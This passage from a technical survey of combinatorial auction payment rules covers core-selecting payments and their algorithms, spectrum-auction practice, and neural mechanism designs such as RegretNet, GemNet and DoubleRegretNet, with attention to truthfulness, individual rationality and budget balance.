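If $z(p)$ exceeds the proposed revenue, step 3 adds the core condition for the coalition $C$ that reaches this maximum. This condition constrains only the payments of winners outside $C$.

In the running example, the algorithm starts with payments of 3 and 4. The lowered bids of L1 and L2 are also 3 and 4, and G still bids 10. G wins against these bids because 10 is more than the proposed revenue of 7, so the algorithm adds the condition $p_1 + p_2 \ge 10$. The smallest total is now 10, and of the payments with that total, (4.5, 5.5) are closest to (3, 4). In the next round, the lowered bids are 4.5 and 5.5, which add up to G's bid of 10, so the algorithm stops. It has solved winner determination five times, three of them to find the winners and the VCG payments.

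Day and Raghavan's three-item example takes one more round. In the first proposal, each winner pays 10, for a total of 30, and the winners' lowered bids are also 10 each. The loser that offers 28 for A and B can join the winner of C for a total of 38, so the winners of A and B must pay at least 28 together. The new proposal is (14, 14, 10). Now the loser that offers 26 for A and C can join the winner of B, who contributes 14, for a total of 40. That exceeds the proposed revenue of 38, so the winners of A and C must pay at least 26 together. The next proposal is (16, 12, 10), which no coalition blocks.

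This example also shows why step 4 fixes the total before measuring distance. The core point closest to the VCG payments is about (14.67, 13.33, 11.33), which costs the winners 39.33 instead of 38. Day and Raghavan's original version has the same first stage, but then chooses the core payments with the lowest total that minimize the largest difference from VCG. In both examples this gives the same result as the quadratic version.

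The algorithm always ends because there are finitely many coalitions and paying the full bids satisfies all their conditions. The result also minimizes revenue over the core. Step 4 imposes only some of the core conditions, so its minimum is never higher than the minimum core revenue. Once its solution satisfies the remaining conditions too, its revenue equals that minimum.

### Run times and faster methods

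Earlier methods simulated an auction in which proxies raise their bids in small steps. Day and Raghavan compare this approach with constraint generation on a small auction with four bidders. The basic simulation needed 3,100 rounds, and the best of several accelerated versions needed 15. Constraint generation had to adjust the payments once.

Each round still requires solving an NP-hard problem. In *Computing Core Payments in Combinatorial Auctions*, Day and Raghavan note that finding any core outcome is NP-hard whenever winner determination is. Their 2007 experiments covered auctions with up to 128 items and 500 bids. Prasad and colleagues report that, for simulated auctions of that size or somewhat smaller, computing the VCG-nearest payments took a geometric mean of 1.7 seconds and just under nine minutes at worst. Computing the VCG payments for the same auctions took slightly longer.

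Bünz, Seuken and Lubin report in *A Faster Core Constraint Generation Algorithm for Combinatorial Auctions* that harder auctions can take days to solve. Their algorithm saves rounds by making each new condition stronger. Suppose three winners bid 10 each for A, B and C, and a loser bids 6 for A and B. The original algorithm may require the three winners together to pay at least 6, set payments of 2 each, and then need another round. Because the loser does not want C, the new algorithm removes the winner of C from the condition, which immediately gives payments of 3, 3 and 0. Bünz and colleagues prove that removing such winners leaves the core unchanged. Their algorithm also splits a coalition's complaint into separate conditions where possible, and adds conditions from the suboptimal solutions that the solver finds along the way.

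Water-filling algorithms start with every winner paying its full bid, then raise all the winners' utilities at the same rate until some coalition is about to block. The utilities of the winners whose payments that coalition limits stop rising, and the others continue. *Exploring Leximin Principle* uses this method to compute the leximin payments exactly. With *k* winners, the algorithm solves winner determination at most *k*(*k* + 1)/2 + 1 times, whereas ordinary constraint generation has no comparable guarantee. Fast Core, which Niazadeh and colleagues designed for advertising auctions, also raises utilities from zero but finds each stopping point by binary search, with a small error.

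The leximin paper compares these methods on 300 simulated auctions with 64 items and 1,000 bids. The table gives averages, and the times for VCG-nearest and zero-nearest include computing the VCG payments.

| Method | Seconds | Revenue | Winners' total utility | Winners with zero utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 3.5 | 11,662 | 513 | 1.7% |
| VCG-nearest | 7.3 | 12,001 | 174 | 31.6% |
| Zero-nearest | 7.4 | 12,001 | 174 | 28.6% |
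| Fast Core | 14.7 | 12,047 | 128 | 12.7% |
| Leximin | 2.8 | 12,027 | 147 | 1.7% |

The approximate method is the slowest here, although it should do better in advertising auctions where winner determination is easy. The exact leximin algorithm is faster than computing VCG payments. It also leaves far fewer winners with nothing, and its total payment is only 0.2% above the minimum.

Moving from VCG to the core raises revenue by only about 3% in these auctions but reduces the winners' utility by two thirds. These figures assume truthful bids, and a winner left with no utility has a strong reason to shade its bid.

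VCG-nearest and zero-nearest give similar results in the table. Prasad and colleagues likewise found little difference in how the two rules divide the extra payments between high and low bidders in auctions with 250 or more bids. Day and Cramton had found that VCG-nearest divides these payments more evenly in auctions with at most 100 bids.

### Core rules in spectrum auctions

Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, tested Day and Raghavan's algorithm and adopted the quadratic version for spectrum auctions planned for 2008. Dutch and Swiss regulators later used the same approach. Prasad and colleagues also list Denmark, Ireland, Mexico and Portugal among the countries that have sold spectrum with core-selecting rules. Bosshard and colleagues count more than ten government spectrum auctions that used VCG-nearest, which raised over $20 billion. The United States planned a core-selecting auction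 of airport landing slots but cancelled it.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used VCG for the assignment stage of its incentive auction, which ended in 2017. In this auction the FCC bought frequencies from television stations and sold them to mobile operators. The main stage determined how many blocks of spectrum each operator won in each area, and the assignment stage then determined which specific frequencies it got. Operators could bid extra for the frequencies they preferred, and the FCC used VCG to set these extra payments partly to keep revenue from shifting out of the main stage.

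Some winners paid nothing for their preferred frequencies even though losing bidders had made competitive offers. Prasad and colleagues cite an analysis by Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov suggesting that a core-selecting rule could have prevented some of these cases, though it would have caused practical difficulties in other stages of the auction.

A core rule cannot raise revenue when the losing bids don't compete with the winning ones. In 7.5% of Prasad and colleagues' simulated auctions, the VCG payments were all zero and already in the core, so every minimum-revenue core rule also charged the winners nothing.

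## How are payment rules learned, and when do they charge a winner more than its bid?

A core-selecting rule never charges a winner more than its bid, because the optimization problem that sets the payments includes that limit as a constraint. A learned payment rule has no such limit by default, so some parameter settings might make bidder L1 pay 8 for an item on which it bid 6.

A designer can impose a constraint on a learned rule in three ways:

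- Build the constraint into the form of the model, so that no setting of the parameters can violate it.
- Penalize violations, by adding a term to the training objective that grows with the average violation.
- Repair the output, by changing any payments or allocations that still violate the constraint after training.

A built-in constraint holds for every set of bids, while a penalty only makes violations rarer or smaller on average. Repairing a trained model usually damages some other property. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) groups methods for making auctions truthful in a similar way, but lists checking a trained model instead of repairing it.

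One of the two main approaches learns prices that cannot depend on the bidder's own bid, which helps with truthfulness but can charge winners more than they bid. The other ensures that no winner pays more than its bid, but has to learn truthfulness from data.

### Reading prices from a classifier

The method that Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2012 and extended in 2015 uses a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The input is everyone's bids, and the category is the bundle that one particular bidder wins. To make training examples, they draw bids from a known distribution, run an existing allocation rule on them, and record which bundle the bidder gets.

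The classifier gives each bundle a score and predicts the bundle with the highest one. Its score for bidder *i* and bundle *S* must have the form

$$f_i(S) = a\, v_i(S) - c(S, v_{-i}), \qquad a > 0$$

Training adjusts the number $a$ and the function $c(S, v_{-i})$, which depends only on the bundle $S$ and the other bidders' bids. Dividing the score by $a$ gives the bidder's value minus $c(S, v_{-i})/a$. Dütting and colleagues use $c(S, v_{-i})/a$ as the bundle's price $t_i(S)$, after shifting the prices so that the empty bundle is free. The allocation rule still decides which bundle each bidder wins, and each winner pays the learned price of its bundle.

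In the running example, with G bidding 10 and L2 bidding 7, the efficient allocation gives A to L1 whenever L1 bids more than 3. A classifier that gets all these cases right must predict "A" for every bid above 3 and "nothing" for every bid below 3, which it can do only if its price for A is 3. That price is the VCG payment, so the classifier doesn't need to be given the VCG formula. Similarly, when Dütting and colleagues trained classifiers on 300 sales of a single item to the highest bidder, the learned payments came close to the second-highest bid.

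Perfect classification means truthfulness because it meets both parts of the condition from the first section. The form of the score keeps a bidder's prices independent of its own report. If the classifier is right, the bundle the bidder wins also has the highest score, so it maximizes the bidder's value minus price. If the allocation rule gives bidder *i* the bundle $S_i$, and the bidder could get any other bundle by some misreport, its regret is

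$$\max_S \left[ v_i(S) - t_i(S) \right] - \left[ v_i(S_i) - t_i(S_i) \right]$$

This is zero when the prediction is correct, and otherwise it measures the gap between the top score and the correct bundle's score. Training the classifier to reduce this gap therefore also reduces average regret.

For some allocation rules, no perfect classifier exists. Dütting and colleagues study a greedy rule, which an auctioneer might use when finding the efficient allocation takes too long. The rule divides each bid by the square root of the number of items in the bundle, then accepts bids in order from the highest result to the lowest, skipping any that conflict with those already accepted.

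Suppose a lone bidder offers 20 for all four items and 12 for item 1 alone. The greedy rule compares 20/2 = 10 with 12 and sells the bidder only item 1. If the bidder instead offers 12 for all four and 5 for item 1, the rule compares 12/2 = 6 with 5 and sells the bidder all four. For honest bidding to be the bidder's best choice in the first case, the four items must cost at least 8 more than item 1. In the second case, they must cost at most 7 more than item 1. No prices satisfy both conditions, so training can at best keep regret low.

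### Why the learned price can exceed the bid

A perfect classifier also satisfies individual rationality. The empty bundle is free and scores zero, so a winning bundle with the highest score cannot cost more than it is worth to the bidder. But even a small error in the learned price can push it above that value.

Suppose the learned price of A is 3.4 instead of 3. If L1 values A at 3.2, the allocation rule still gives it the item, and L1 pays 0.2 more than its value. The price cannot adjust because, by design, it does not depend on L1's bid. Prices that are too high therefore break individual rationality for winners near the threshold. If the learned price is 2.6, no winner overpays, but an L1 that values A at 2.8 loses the item and could gain 0.2 by bidding above 3. Prices that are too low therefore create only regret.

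Charging the bid whenever the learned price is higher would prevent overcharging, but the winners affected would then pay their bids, which gives them a reason to bid below their values. Suppose the learned price of A is 6.5 and L1 values A at 6. With the cap, L1 pays 6 if it bids honestly, but it could bid 3.1 and pay 3.1.

*Designing Incentive Compatible Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions with Structural SVMs* (Jirapinyo, 2011) reports individual rationality violations of 1% to 16% in the harder auctions with several bundle bids per bidder. Auctions of substitutes were harder to learn than auctions of complements. With complements, the efficient allocation usually gave one bidder everything, so the classifier mostly had to predict whether a bidder won everything or nothing. With substitutes, it had to recognize many small bundles. In both cases, nearly half of the classifier's errors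 were predictions that a winning bidder won nothing, and this kind of error overcharges the winner.

VCG payments can overcharge winners even without learning, because they are guaranteed not to exceed a winner's bid only when the allocation is efficient. When Dütting and colleagues applied the VCG formula to greedy allocations, it charged between 12% and 22% of bidders more than their value in auctions of substitutes.

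### Three remedies and what they cost

Dütting and colleagues tried three ways to reduce these violations:

- An offset subtracts the same amount from every learned price, stopping at zero.
- An adjusted loss makes it more costly, during training, for the classifier to predict "nothing" for a bidder that won something.
- Cancellation takes the bundle away from any winner whose price exceeds its bid, and charges that winner nothing.

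The adjusted loss is a penalty, while the offset and cancellation are repairs. Only cancellation removes every violation.

They tested these remedies on greedy allocations of five items, in the setting with low complementarity, where the items were substitutes. Each bidder bid on three bundles, with values between 0 and 1. The table gives some of the results. A loss of 1 treats all errors alike. The last column shows how much of the allocation's value remains, on average, if the auctioneer also cancels the sales that violate individual rationality.

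| Loss for predicting "nothing" for a winner | Offset | Share of bidders paying more than their value | Their average overcharge | Average regret | Value left after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 27.9% | 0.177 | 0.058 | 34.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 24.8% | 0.151 | 0.049 | 40.7% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 19.1% | 0.131 | 0.043 | 52.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 9.7% | 0.109 | 0.053 | 73.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.7% | 0.086 | 0.097 | 91.4% |

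From the first row to the last, violations fall from 27.9% of bidders to 2.7%, while regret dips from 0.058 to 0.043 and then rises to 0.097. Regret falls at first because reducing overcharges also reduces regret. An overcharged bidder could have bid nothing and paid nothing, so its regret is at least as large as its overcharge. In the first row, overcharges average 0.049 across all bidders and account for most of the regret. In the last row, they account for only about 0.002 of the 0.097. Nearly all the rest comes from bidders who would rather have won other bundles because those were priced so low.

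The violation rates also understate how often winners are overcharged, because they count losing bidders, who pay nothing. In a similar auction of Jirapinyo's, 46% of bidders won nothing under an efficient allocation. If the share was about the same here, a rate of 27.9% would mean roughly half the winners paid too much. This helps explain why cancelling sales to overcharged winners removes about two thirds of the value.

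In the running example, cancelling L1's purchase would leave A unsold and reduce the value of the allocation from 13 to 7. The outcome would be inefficient, so it could not be in the core. Even in the last row of the table, cancellation reduces the value by almost 9%.

### RegretNet

RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns the allocation and payment rules together, using two neural networks that each take all the bids as input. The allocation network outputs the probability $z_{i,S}$ that bidder *i* gets bundle *S*, so the allocation may be random. The payment network outputs what each bidder pays.

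The aim is to maximize revenue among truthful auctions. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of both networks, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\sum_i p_i(v)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_i(\theta) = 0 \text{ for every } i$$

Here $r_i(\theta)$ is bidder *i*'s expected regret:

$$r_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_{v_i'} u_i(v_i; v_i', v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i; v_i, v_{-i})\Big]$$

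The first argument of $u_i$ is the bidder's true value and the others are the reports. Regret is never negative, so an average of zero means no bidder can gain by misreporting, except perhaps in cases with probability zero.

The maximum inside this formula has no closed form, so each round of training includes a search for profitable misreports. A round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of 128 sets of values from the assumed distribution.
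2. For each bidder in each set, start from some misreport and change it in 25 small steps, each in the direction that most increases that bidder's utility, with the other reports fixed.
3. Estimate regret as the average gain from the misreports found, and adjust the networks' parameters to reduce the objective given below.
4. After every 100 batches, increase the weight on each bidder's regret in proportion to the regret that remains.

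The objective in step 3 is called an augmented Lagrangian. Writing $\hat r_i$ for the estimated regret, it is

$$-\text{revenue} + \sum_i \lambda_i \hat r_i(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \hat r_i(\theta)\Big)^2$$

Step 4 replaces each weight $\lambda_i$ with $\lambda_i + \rho\, \hat r_i(\theta)$. If the weights were fixed, the designer would have to guess how much revenue a unit of regret is worth. Too low a guess would leave bidders with large gains from lying, and too high a guess would sacrifice revenue. Because the weights instead keep rising while regret persists, training favours revenue at first and truthfulness later. The search in step 2 can miss the best misreport, in which case $\hat r_i(\theta)$ underestimates regret.

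Dütting and colleagues tested RegretNet on auctions whose best design is known. With one bidder and two items, each with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best truthful auction earns 0.550 on average. RegretNet earned 0.554, which was possible only because it was not quite truthful. Its measured regret was below 0.001, so a very small violation was enough to raise revenue by 0.7%.

Dütting and colleagues also trained RegretNet on two auctions in which two bidders bid on each of two items and on the pair. It earned 2.871 in one and 4.270 in the other, while the best truthful auctions found by earlier search methods earned 2.765 and 4.209. Measured regret was again below 0.001, and they consider it very unlikely that this regret explains the whole difference.

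### Why RegretNet never overcharges a truthful bidder

The payment network does not output an amount of money. It outputs a fraction $\tilde p_i$ between 0 and 1, and bidder *i* pays that fraction of the reported value of what it gets:

$$p_i(b) = \tilde p_i(b) \sum_S z_{i,S}(b)\, b_i(S)$$

If L1 bids 6 for A and wins it for certain, it pays between 0 and 6 whatever the parameters are, even before training. The bound also holds for bids unlike any in the training data, which no penalty could guarantee.

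An older method, which lacks such a guarantee, divides each value range into a few bins, solves a linear program for the best auction on that grid, and rounds actual bids to the nearest grid point. A bidder whose bid is rounded up can pay more than its value. When Dütting and colleagues ran this method for two bidders and three items, with five bins per item, violations of individual rationality averaged 0.027, and the linear program took 69 hours to solve. RegretNet took about nine hours on the same auction and had no violations.

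The formula for $p_i$ sets the payment as a fraction of the expected value of a lottery, so a bidder could still pay and then win nothing. If L1 bids 6 and gets A with probability one half, its expected value is 3, and a fraction of 0.8 gives a payment of 2.4. If the auctioneer always collects 2.4, L1 is worse off half the time. The auctioneer can avoid this by drawing the lottery first and charging L1 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 only if it wins. The average payment is the same, so a risk-neutral bidder has the same incentives, and no truthful bidder pays more than its value for what it wins.

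The drawback of this guarantee is that L1's payment depends on its own bid. To reproduce the VCG payment of 3 for A, the network would have to lower the fraction as L1's bid rises, from 1 at a bid of 3 to 0.5 at a bid of 6 and 0.4 at a bid of 7.5. If the fraction were 0.5 at every bid, L1 would pay 3 after an honest bid of 6, but could pay about 1.5 by bidding just above 3.

With the classifier, a small change in a bid changes the payment only if it also changes the bundle the bidder wins. RegretNet doesn't guarantee this. Its payment network has to learn how the fraction of the bid it charges should fall as the bid rises, for every combination of the other bids. Any error gives some bidder a reason to misreport, so RegretNet is only approximately truthful, though it satisfies individual rationality exactly.

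### CANet and CAFormer

Dütting and colleagues applied RegretNet to bundle bids only in settings with two bidders and two items. *Advancing Differentiable Economics* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2025) extends the approach to more items with two designs. CANet uses fully connected networks. CAFormer uses attention, a mechanism also used in language models, and treats bidders and bundles as unordered sets, so swapping two bidders' bids swaps their outcomes. Both keep RegretNet's payment formula, so they are individually rational by construction.

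Their main addition keeps the networks from selling an item twice. The allocation network first divides each item's probability among the bundles that contain it. A bundle's probability is the smallest share it receives from any of its items. The network then divides that probability among the bidders and limits each bidder's total.

Pham and colleagues also changed the training objective. In RegretNet, the weight on regret can grow so large that revenue has little influence on training, which becomes unstable. They made the weights on revenue and regret sum to 1 and set a target for regret that falls during training from 0.05 to between 0.0008 and 0.003, so training still allows a small amount of regret.

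The table compares average revenue in auctions with two bidders. Each bundle is worth the sum of its items' values plus a random amount between −1 and 1. In the symmetric auctions, each item is worth between 1 and 2 to each bidder. In the asymmetric ones, the second bidder's item values range from 1 to 5. The truthful auctions in the third column are variants of VCG that give some bidders or allocations extra weight.

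| Auction | VCG | Best truthful auction found by search | CANet | CAFormer | CAFormer's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 2 items | 2.405 | 2.770 | 2.904 | 2.919 | 0.001 |
| Symmetric, 3 items | 3.537 | 4.166 | 4.369 | 4.388 | 0.002 |
| Symmetric, 5 items | 5.838 | 7.280 | 7.304 | 7.318 | 0.003 |
| Asymmetric, 2 items | 2.847 | 4.240 | 4.285 | 4.403 | 0.002 |
| Asymmetric, 3 items | 4.239 | 5.916 | 6.556 | 6.693 | 0.001 |
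| Asymmetric, 5 items | 6.987 | 11.140 | 11.393 | 11.534 | 0.004 |

CAFormer earns the most revenue in every case, but its lead over the best truthful auction ranges from 13% with three asymmetric items to 0.5% with five symmetric ones. The smallest lead is hard to interpret because allowing a little regret can raise revenue slightly. Pham and colleagues warn that the revenue figures may be too high if the search underestimates regret.

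Individual rationality also depends on whether the auctioneer can carry out the lottery. Suppose there are three items and three bidders, and each bidder should win a different pair of items with probability one half. Each item's probabilities add up to 1, which satisfies the conditions Pham and colleagues impose. But any two pairs share an item, so only one bidder can win in each draw. The three bidders' probabilities add up to 1.5, so no lottery can produce them. The theorem Pham and colleagues cite to show that a suitable lottery exists covers one-to-one assignments, not overlapping bundles.

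If each bidder values its pair at 10 and the payment fraction is 0.8, the formula sets an average payment of 4. But at best, the auctioneer can give each bidder its pair a third of the time, which is worth only 3.33 on average. Charging 8 only to the actual winner would restore individual rationality, but revenue would average 8 instead of the 12 the formula predicts. Pham and colleagues tested only auctions with two bidders.

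### Menus with a free empty option

A third design satisfies both truthfulness and individual rationality exactly. For each bidder, the auctioneer draws up a menu of bundles and prices using only the other bidders' bids, then gives the bidder whichever option is best according to its own bid. This meets both parts of the condition for truthfulness. The menu always includes the option of getting nothing for free, so a truthful bidder never pays more than its bundle is worth to it.

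VCG can also take this form, with menus that offer A to L1 for 3, B to L2 for 4, and the pair to G for 13.

RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues describe alongside RegretNet, learns such a menu for a single bidder. Each option *k* gives the bidder a list of probabilities $\alpha_k$, one for each item, at a price $\beta_k$. If $v$ is the list of the bidder's values for the items, its utility is

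$$u(v) = \max\Big\{0,\; \max_k \left(\alpha_k \cdot v - \beta_k\right)\Big\}$$

The zero represents the option of receiving nothing and paying nothing. Training adjusts the probabilities and prices to raise revenue and does not need to search for misreports. In the auction where RegretNet earned 0.554, RochetNet earned 0.550, exactly the best possible revenue, after less than ten minutes of training.

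With several bidders, pricing errors cause a different problem. Suppose L1 values A at 2.8, while L2 and G bid 7 and 10 as before. L1's correct price for A is 3, which L1 would decline, but a network with a small error sets it at 2.6, and L1 accepts. G's price for the pair is 2.8 + 7 = 9.8, so G also accepts, and the auctioneer has sold A twice.

Taking A back from L1 whenever this happens would make the auction untruthful, because L1 could report a value of 3.1 and raise G's price to 10.1. G would then decline, and L1 would keep A for 2.6. L1 cannot change its own menu, but it can change G's menu and so affect whether their choices conflict.

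Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GemNet*, deal with this by combining all three ways of imposing a constraint. Their networks build in truthfulness and individual rationality by computing each bidder's menu from the other bids and always including the free empty option. During training, a penalty discourages menus from which bidders would choose more of an item than exists. After training, a repair changes the prices to remove the conflicts that remain. The repair has three steps:

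1. Lay a grid over the possible values of all bidders.
2. Take the bidders in turn. For each combination of the others' values on the grid, find the smallest price changes that make the bidder prefer an option compatible with the others' choices, whatever its own value on the grid.
3. Require the preferred option to win by a safety margin, large enough that no conflict can appear between grid points.

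In the example, raising L1's price for A back to 3 is enough. A solution always exists, because the repair can raise prices until the bidder prefers to take nothing. The safety margin relies on a limit on how fast the networks' outputs can change as bids change. The linear program with five bins had no such limit, and its guarantees held only on the grid.

The following table shows how each method handles the three requirements.

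| Method | Truthfulness | Individual rationality | No item sold twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Prices built in to be independent of the own bid; the rest trained | Penalty and repair | Guaranteed by the existing allocation rule |
| RegretNet | Penalty | Built in | Built in |
| RochetNet | Built in | Built in | No conflict with a single bidder |
| GemNet | Built in | Built in | Penalty and repair |

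None of the methods for several bidders builds in all three. GemNet meets the third through a computationally heavy repair after training. For two bidders and two items, with 10,000 grid points per bidder, the basic repair would require solving 10,000 optimization problems that take nearly three hours each on average. Wang and colleagues skip the grid points where the trained menus already work and simplify the rest, which leaves 3,527 problems of about one second each. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items, and their auctions had at most eight bidders and ten items. GemNet's revenue was slightly lower than that of RegretNet, which is not exactly truthful, and higher than that of the truthful VCG variants they tested.

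GemNet covers only bidders who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values or who want a single item. It therefore cannot represent G, who values the pair at 10 and each item alone at 0. *BundleFlow* (2025) learns menus for a bidder with arbitrary bundle values, but only for one bidder at a time, so no conflicts can arise. With 150 items there are about 10^45 bundles, too many to list a probability for each. Each menu option therefore has a simple starting distribution, which a fixed, previously trained transformation turns into a distribution over bundles. Training then adjusts only the starting distributions and the prices. With 50 to 150 items, *BundleFlow* reports 1.11 to 2.23 times the revenue of simpler menus.

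## Why is budget balance harder to build into a learned mechanism than individual rationality?

In the running example, budget balance holds automatically because the seller places no value on the items and RegretNet's payments are never negative. It becomes difficult when the mechanism must also pay participants, as in an exchange with several owners, a procurement auction, or a scheme that returns its revenue to the bidders. Budget balance then limits the sum of all payments, while individual rationality still limits each participant's payment separately.

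### Limits on a single payment

Suppose again that a buyer values an item at 8 and its owner values it at 5. RegretNet's formula charges the buyer a fraction $f$ of its bid. A network can treat the owner in a similar way by dividing its asking price by another fraction, $g$. Whatever the fractions are, the buyer then pays at most 8 and the owner receives at least 5. But if both fractions are 0.7, the buyer pays 5.60, the owner receives 7.14, and the auctioneer loses 1.54. The auctioneer avoids a loss only if

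$$8f \ge \frac{5}{g}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad fg \ge \frac{5}{8}$$

Individual rationality requires only that each fraction lie between 0 and 1, which a standard output function guarantees. Budget balance constrains the two fractions jointly, because their product must reach a value that changes with the bids.

Each spending limit applies to a single bidder, so a designer could build these limits into the network too. If a bidder bids 10 but can spend only 3, the network could charge it a fraction of 3. *Deep Learning for Revenue-Optimal Auctions with Budgets* (Feng, Narasimhan and Parkes, 2018) instead uses penalties for both spending limits and individual rationality. Its payment network can output any non-negative amount. In its model, a bidder that pays more than its limit has a utility of minus infinity, so the search for profitable misreports skips any that would push the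 payment over the limit.

The penalties leave small violations. With one item and one bidder, whose value and spending limit are both uniform between 0 and 1, the best truthful auction earns 0.192. The learned auction earned 0.196, which it could do only by breaking some of the conditions. On average it charged 0.002 more than the bidder's value and 0.001 more than the bidder's limit, and regret was 0.002. Measured regret also depended on how many misreports Feng and colleagues tried. In a two-item auction, it rose from 0.0018 with 100 misreports per case to 0.0029 with 1,600.

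Spending limits also complicate lotteries. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10, can spend at most 3, and wins with probability one half. An average payment of 3 is within its limit and below its expected value of 5. But if the auctioneer always collects 3, the bidder sometimes pays without getting the item. If the auctioneer collects only after a win, it must charge 6 to average 3, and 6 is over the bidder's limit.

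### Sharing out the deficit

A designer can in fact build an output layer that guarantees both individual rationality and budget balance. Let $W$ be the total value that the chosen trades create, and let $u_i \ge 0$ be the gain the network proposes for participant *i*. The auctioneer is left with $W - \sum_i u_i$. If this is negative, the layer multiplies every gain by

$$\lambda = \frac{W}{\sum_i u_i}$$

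The gains stay nonnegative and now add up to $W$, so everyone still trades within their bids and the auctioneer breaks even. This works for any parameters, as long as the chosen trades do not reduce total value. For the buyer at 8 and the owner at 5, the VCG gains are 3 each, so scaling them down makes λ one half and gives a price of 6.5, the same as the Threshold rule.

But λ depends on everyone's reports, which changes the incentives. Lubin and Parkes (2012), in *Quantifying the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms via Metrics on Payoff Distributions*, study exchanges that cut the VCG discounts to fit the available surplus, like those Parkes and colleagues designed. A trader's regret is exactly the part of its VCG discount that it loses. So if the exchange hands out the whole surplus, the regrets add up to the deficit that VCG would have run. In the example, each trader loses 1.5 of its discount,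 and together they lose 3, which is the deficit the auctioneer avoids.

Their simulations of combinatorial exchanges show the same thing. Six ways of dividing the surplus all left a total regret of 59% of the gains from trade, and charging everyone what they bid left 159%. The division still matters once traders adjust their bids. The Small rule, which pays the smallest VCG discounts first, led to the least misreporting and the highest efficiency in equilibrium, although its largest individual regret was more than three times the Threshold rule's. A network trained to keep regrets evenly low may therefore not give the best exchange.

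The size of the best misreport also depends on how much of the VCG discounts the rule withholds. In one model in *Games and Meta-Games* (2015), it was twice as large when the rule withheld three quarters of the discounts as when it withheld one quarter.

Budget balance is harder to build in mainly because it can rule out the VCG payments. A layer that guarantees individual rationality still allows them, so training can in principle bring regret down to zero. A layer that also guarantees budget balance excludes them whenever VCG runs a deficit. By the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, no setting of the parameters can then make trade both truthful and always efficient between a buyer and an owner whose possible values overlap. Training can reduce regret to zero only by giving up some worthwhile trades.

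### DoubleRegretNet

*Neural Double Auction Mechanism* (Suehara, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) uses a network to choose which trades to give up. Its DoubleRegretNet extends RegretNet to markets for identical items, where each buyer wants one and each owner has one. A matching network outputs the probability that each buyer trades with each owner. A payment network and a revenue network output the fractions $f$ and $g$ for every trader, which guarantees individual rationality for buyers and owners.

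Budget balance and truthfulness depend on penalties. Training maximizes the total value that trade creates, subject to zero regret for every trader and a zero deficit penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max\Big\{0,\; \sum_j r_j(v) - \sum_i p_i(v)\Big\}\Big]$$

Here $r_j$ is what owner *j* receives and $p_i$ is what buyer *i* pays. Because of the maximum, a surplus in one auction cannot cancel a deficit in another. A penalty of exactly zero would therefore rule out deficits in all but a negligible set of cases, which is a stronger condition than budget balance in expectation. The augmented Lagrangian method brings the penalty close to zero, but rarely to exactly zero.

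Suehara and colleagues trained the networks on 640,000 sets of values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared the results with VCG and with McAfee's auction, which avoids a deficit by sometimes dropping a worthwhile trade. The table gives regret as an average per trader.

| Buyers and owners | Value, McAfee | Value, VCG | Value, DoubleRegretNet | Average deficit, VCG | Average deficit, DoubleRegretNet | Regret, DoubleRegretNet |
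|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.376 | 0.437 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 0.00002 | 0.005 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.640 | 0.703 | 0.683 | 0.236 | 0.00007 | 0.005 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.074 | 1.135 | 1.123 | 0.227 | 0.00015 | 0.010 |

With two buyers and two owners, DoubleRegretNet achieves 95% of the possible value, compared with 86% for McAfee's auction. With five of each, it achieves 99%, compared with 95%. DoubleRegretNet's average deficit is more than a thousand times smaller than VCG's in every setting, although it grows with the size of the market.

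DoubleRegretNet replaces part of the VCG deficit with regret. Its average regret of 0.010 per trader totals about 0.10 across ten traders, nearly half of the 0.227 that VCG loses. That total is also twice the value DoubleRegretNet adds over McAfee's auction, which has no regret. The value figures assume honest reports, so its true advantage over McAfee's auction could be smaller.

The formula for owners also creates an incentive problem, because an owner's revenue is proportional to its asking price. To pay 0.5 to an owner who asks 0.01, the network must output a fraction of 0.02, and an owner who asks 0 receives nothing. Owners with very low values therefore have a reason to ask for more unless the network adjusts the fraction precisely.

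### What a small average deficit allows

An average deficit as small as 0.00002 does not limit the loss in any particular auction. For two buyers and two owners, Suehara and colleagues tested every combination of values in steps of 0.1, or 14,641 auctions. The deficits totaled about 0.3, which might have come from thousands of tiny shortfalls or from a single auction that lost more than VCG does on average.

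The average limits how often large losses occur. At most one test auction in 5,000 can have lost 0.1 or more, because otherwise the average would be higher. But we can infer little from it about the worst possible loss on bids outside the test, and the formula for owners has no upper limit.

Traders also choose their own reports, so the bids a deployed mechanism receives may differ from the test data. If one company controlled both a buyer and an owner, it could search for bids at which the owner receives more than the buyer pays, since the auctioneer's loss would be its profit. An average over honest reports does not measure this risk.

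Random matching can cause further losses. Suppose a buyer pays 5 and is equally likely to trade with an owner who would receive 4 or one who would receive 6. Payments balance on average, but the auctioneer loses 1 whenever the buyer is matched with the second owner. Such losses should be uncommon in DoubleRegretNet, whose matching was close to deterministic in these tests.

### Learning only the part that ignores a participant's own report

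Another group of methods keeps efficiency and exact truthfulness and leaves budget balance to training. In the Green-Laffont family of payments, participant *i* gets its VCG utility plus an adjustment $h_i(v_{-i})$ that depends only on the others' reports. A network can learn this adjustment without affecting truthfulness, as long as its output for *i* does not depend on *i*'s own report.

Let $m_i$ be the amount that *i* adds to the total value $W$, which is also its VCG utility. The two conditions become

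$$h_i \ge -m_i \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i h_i \le W - \sum_i m_i$$

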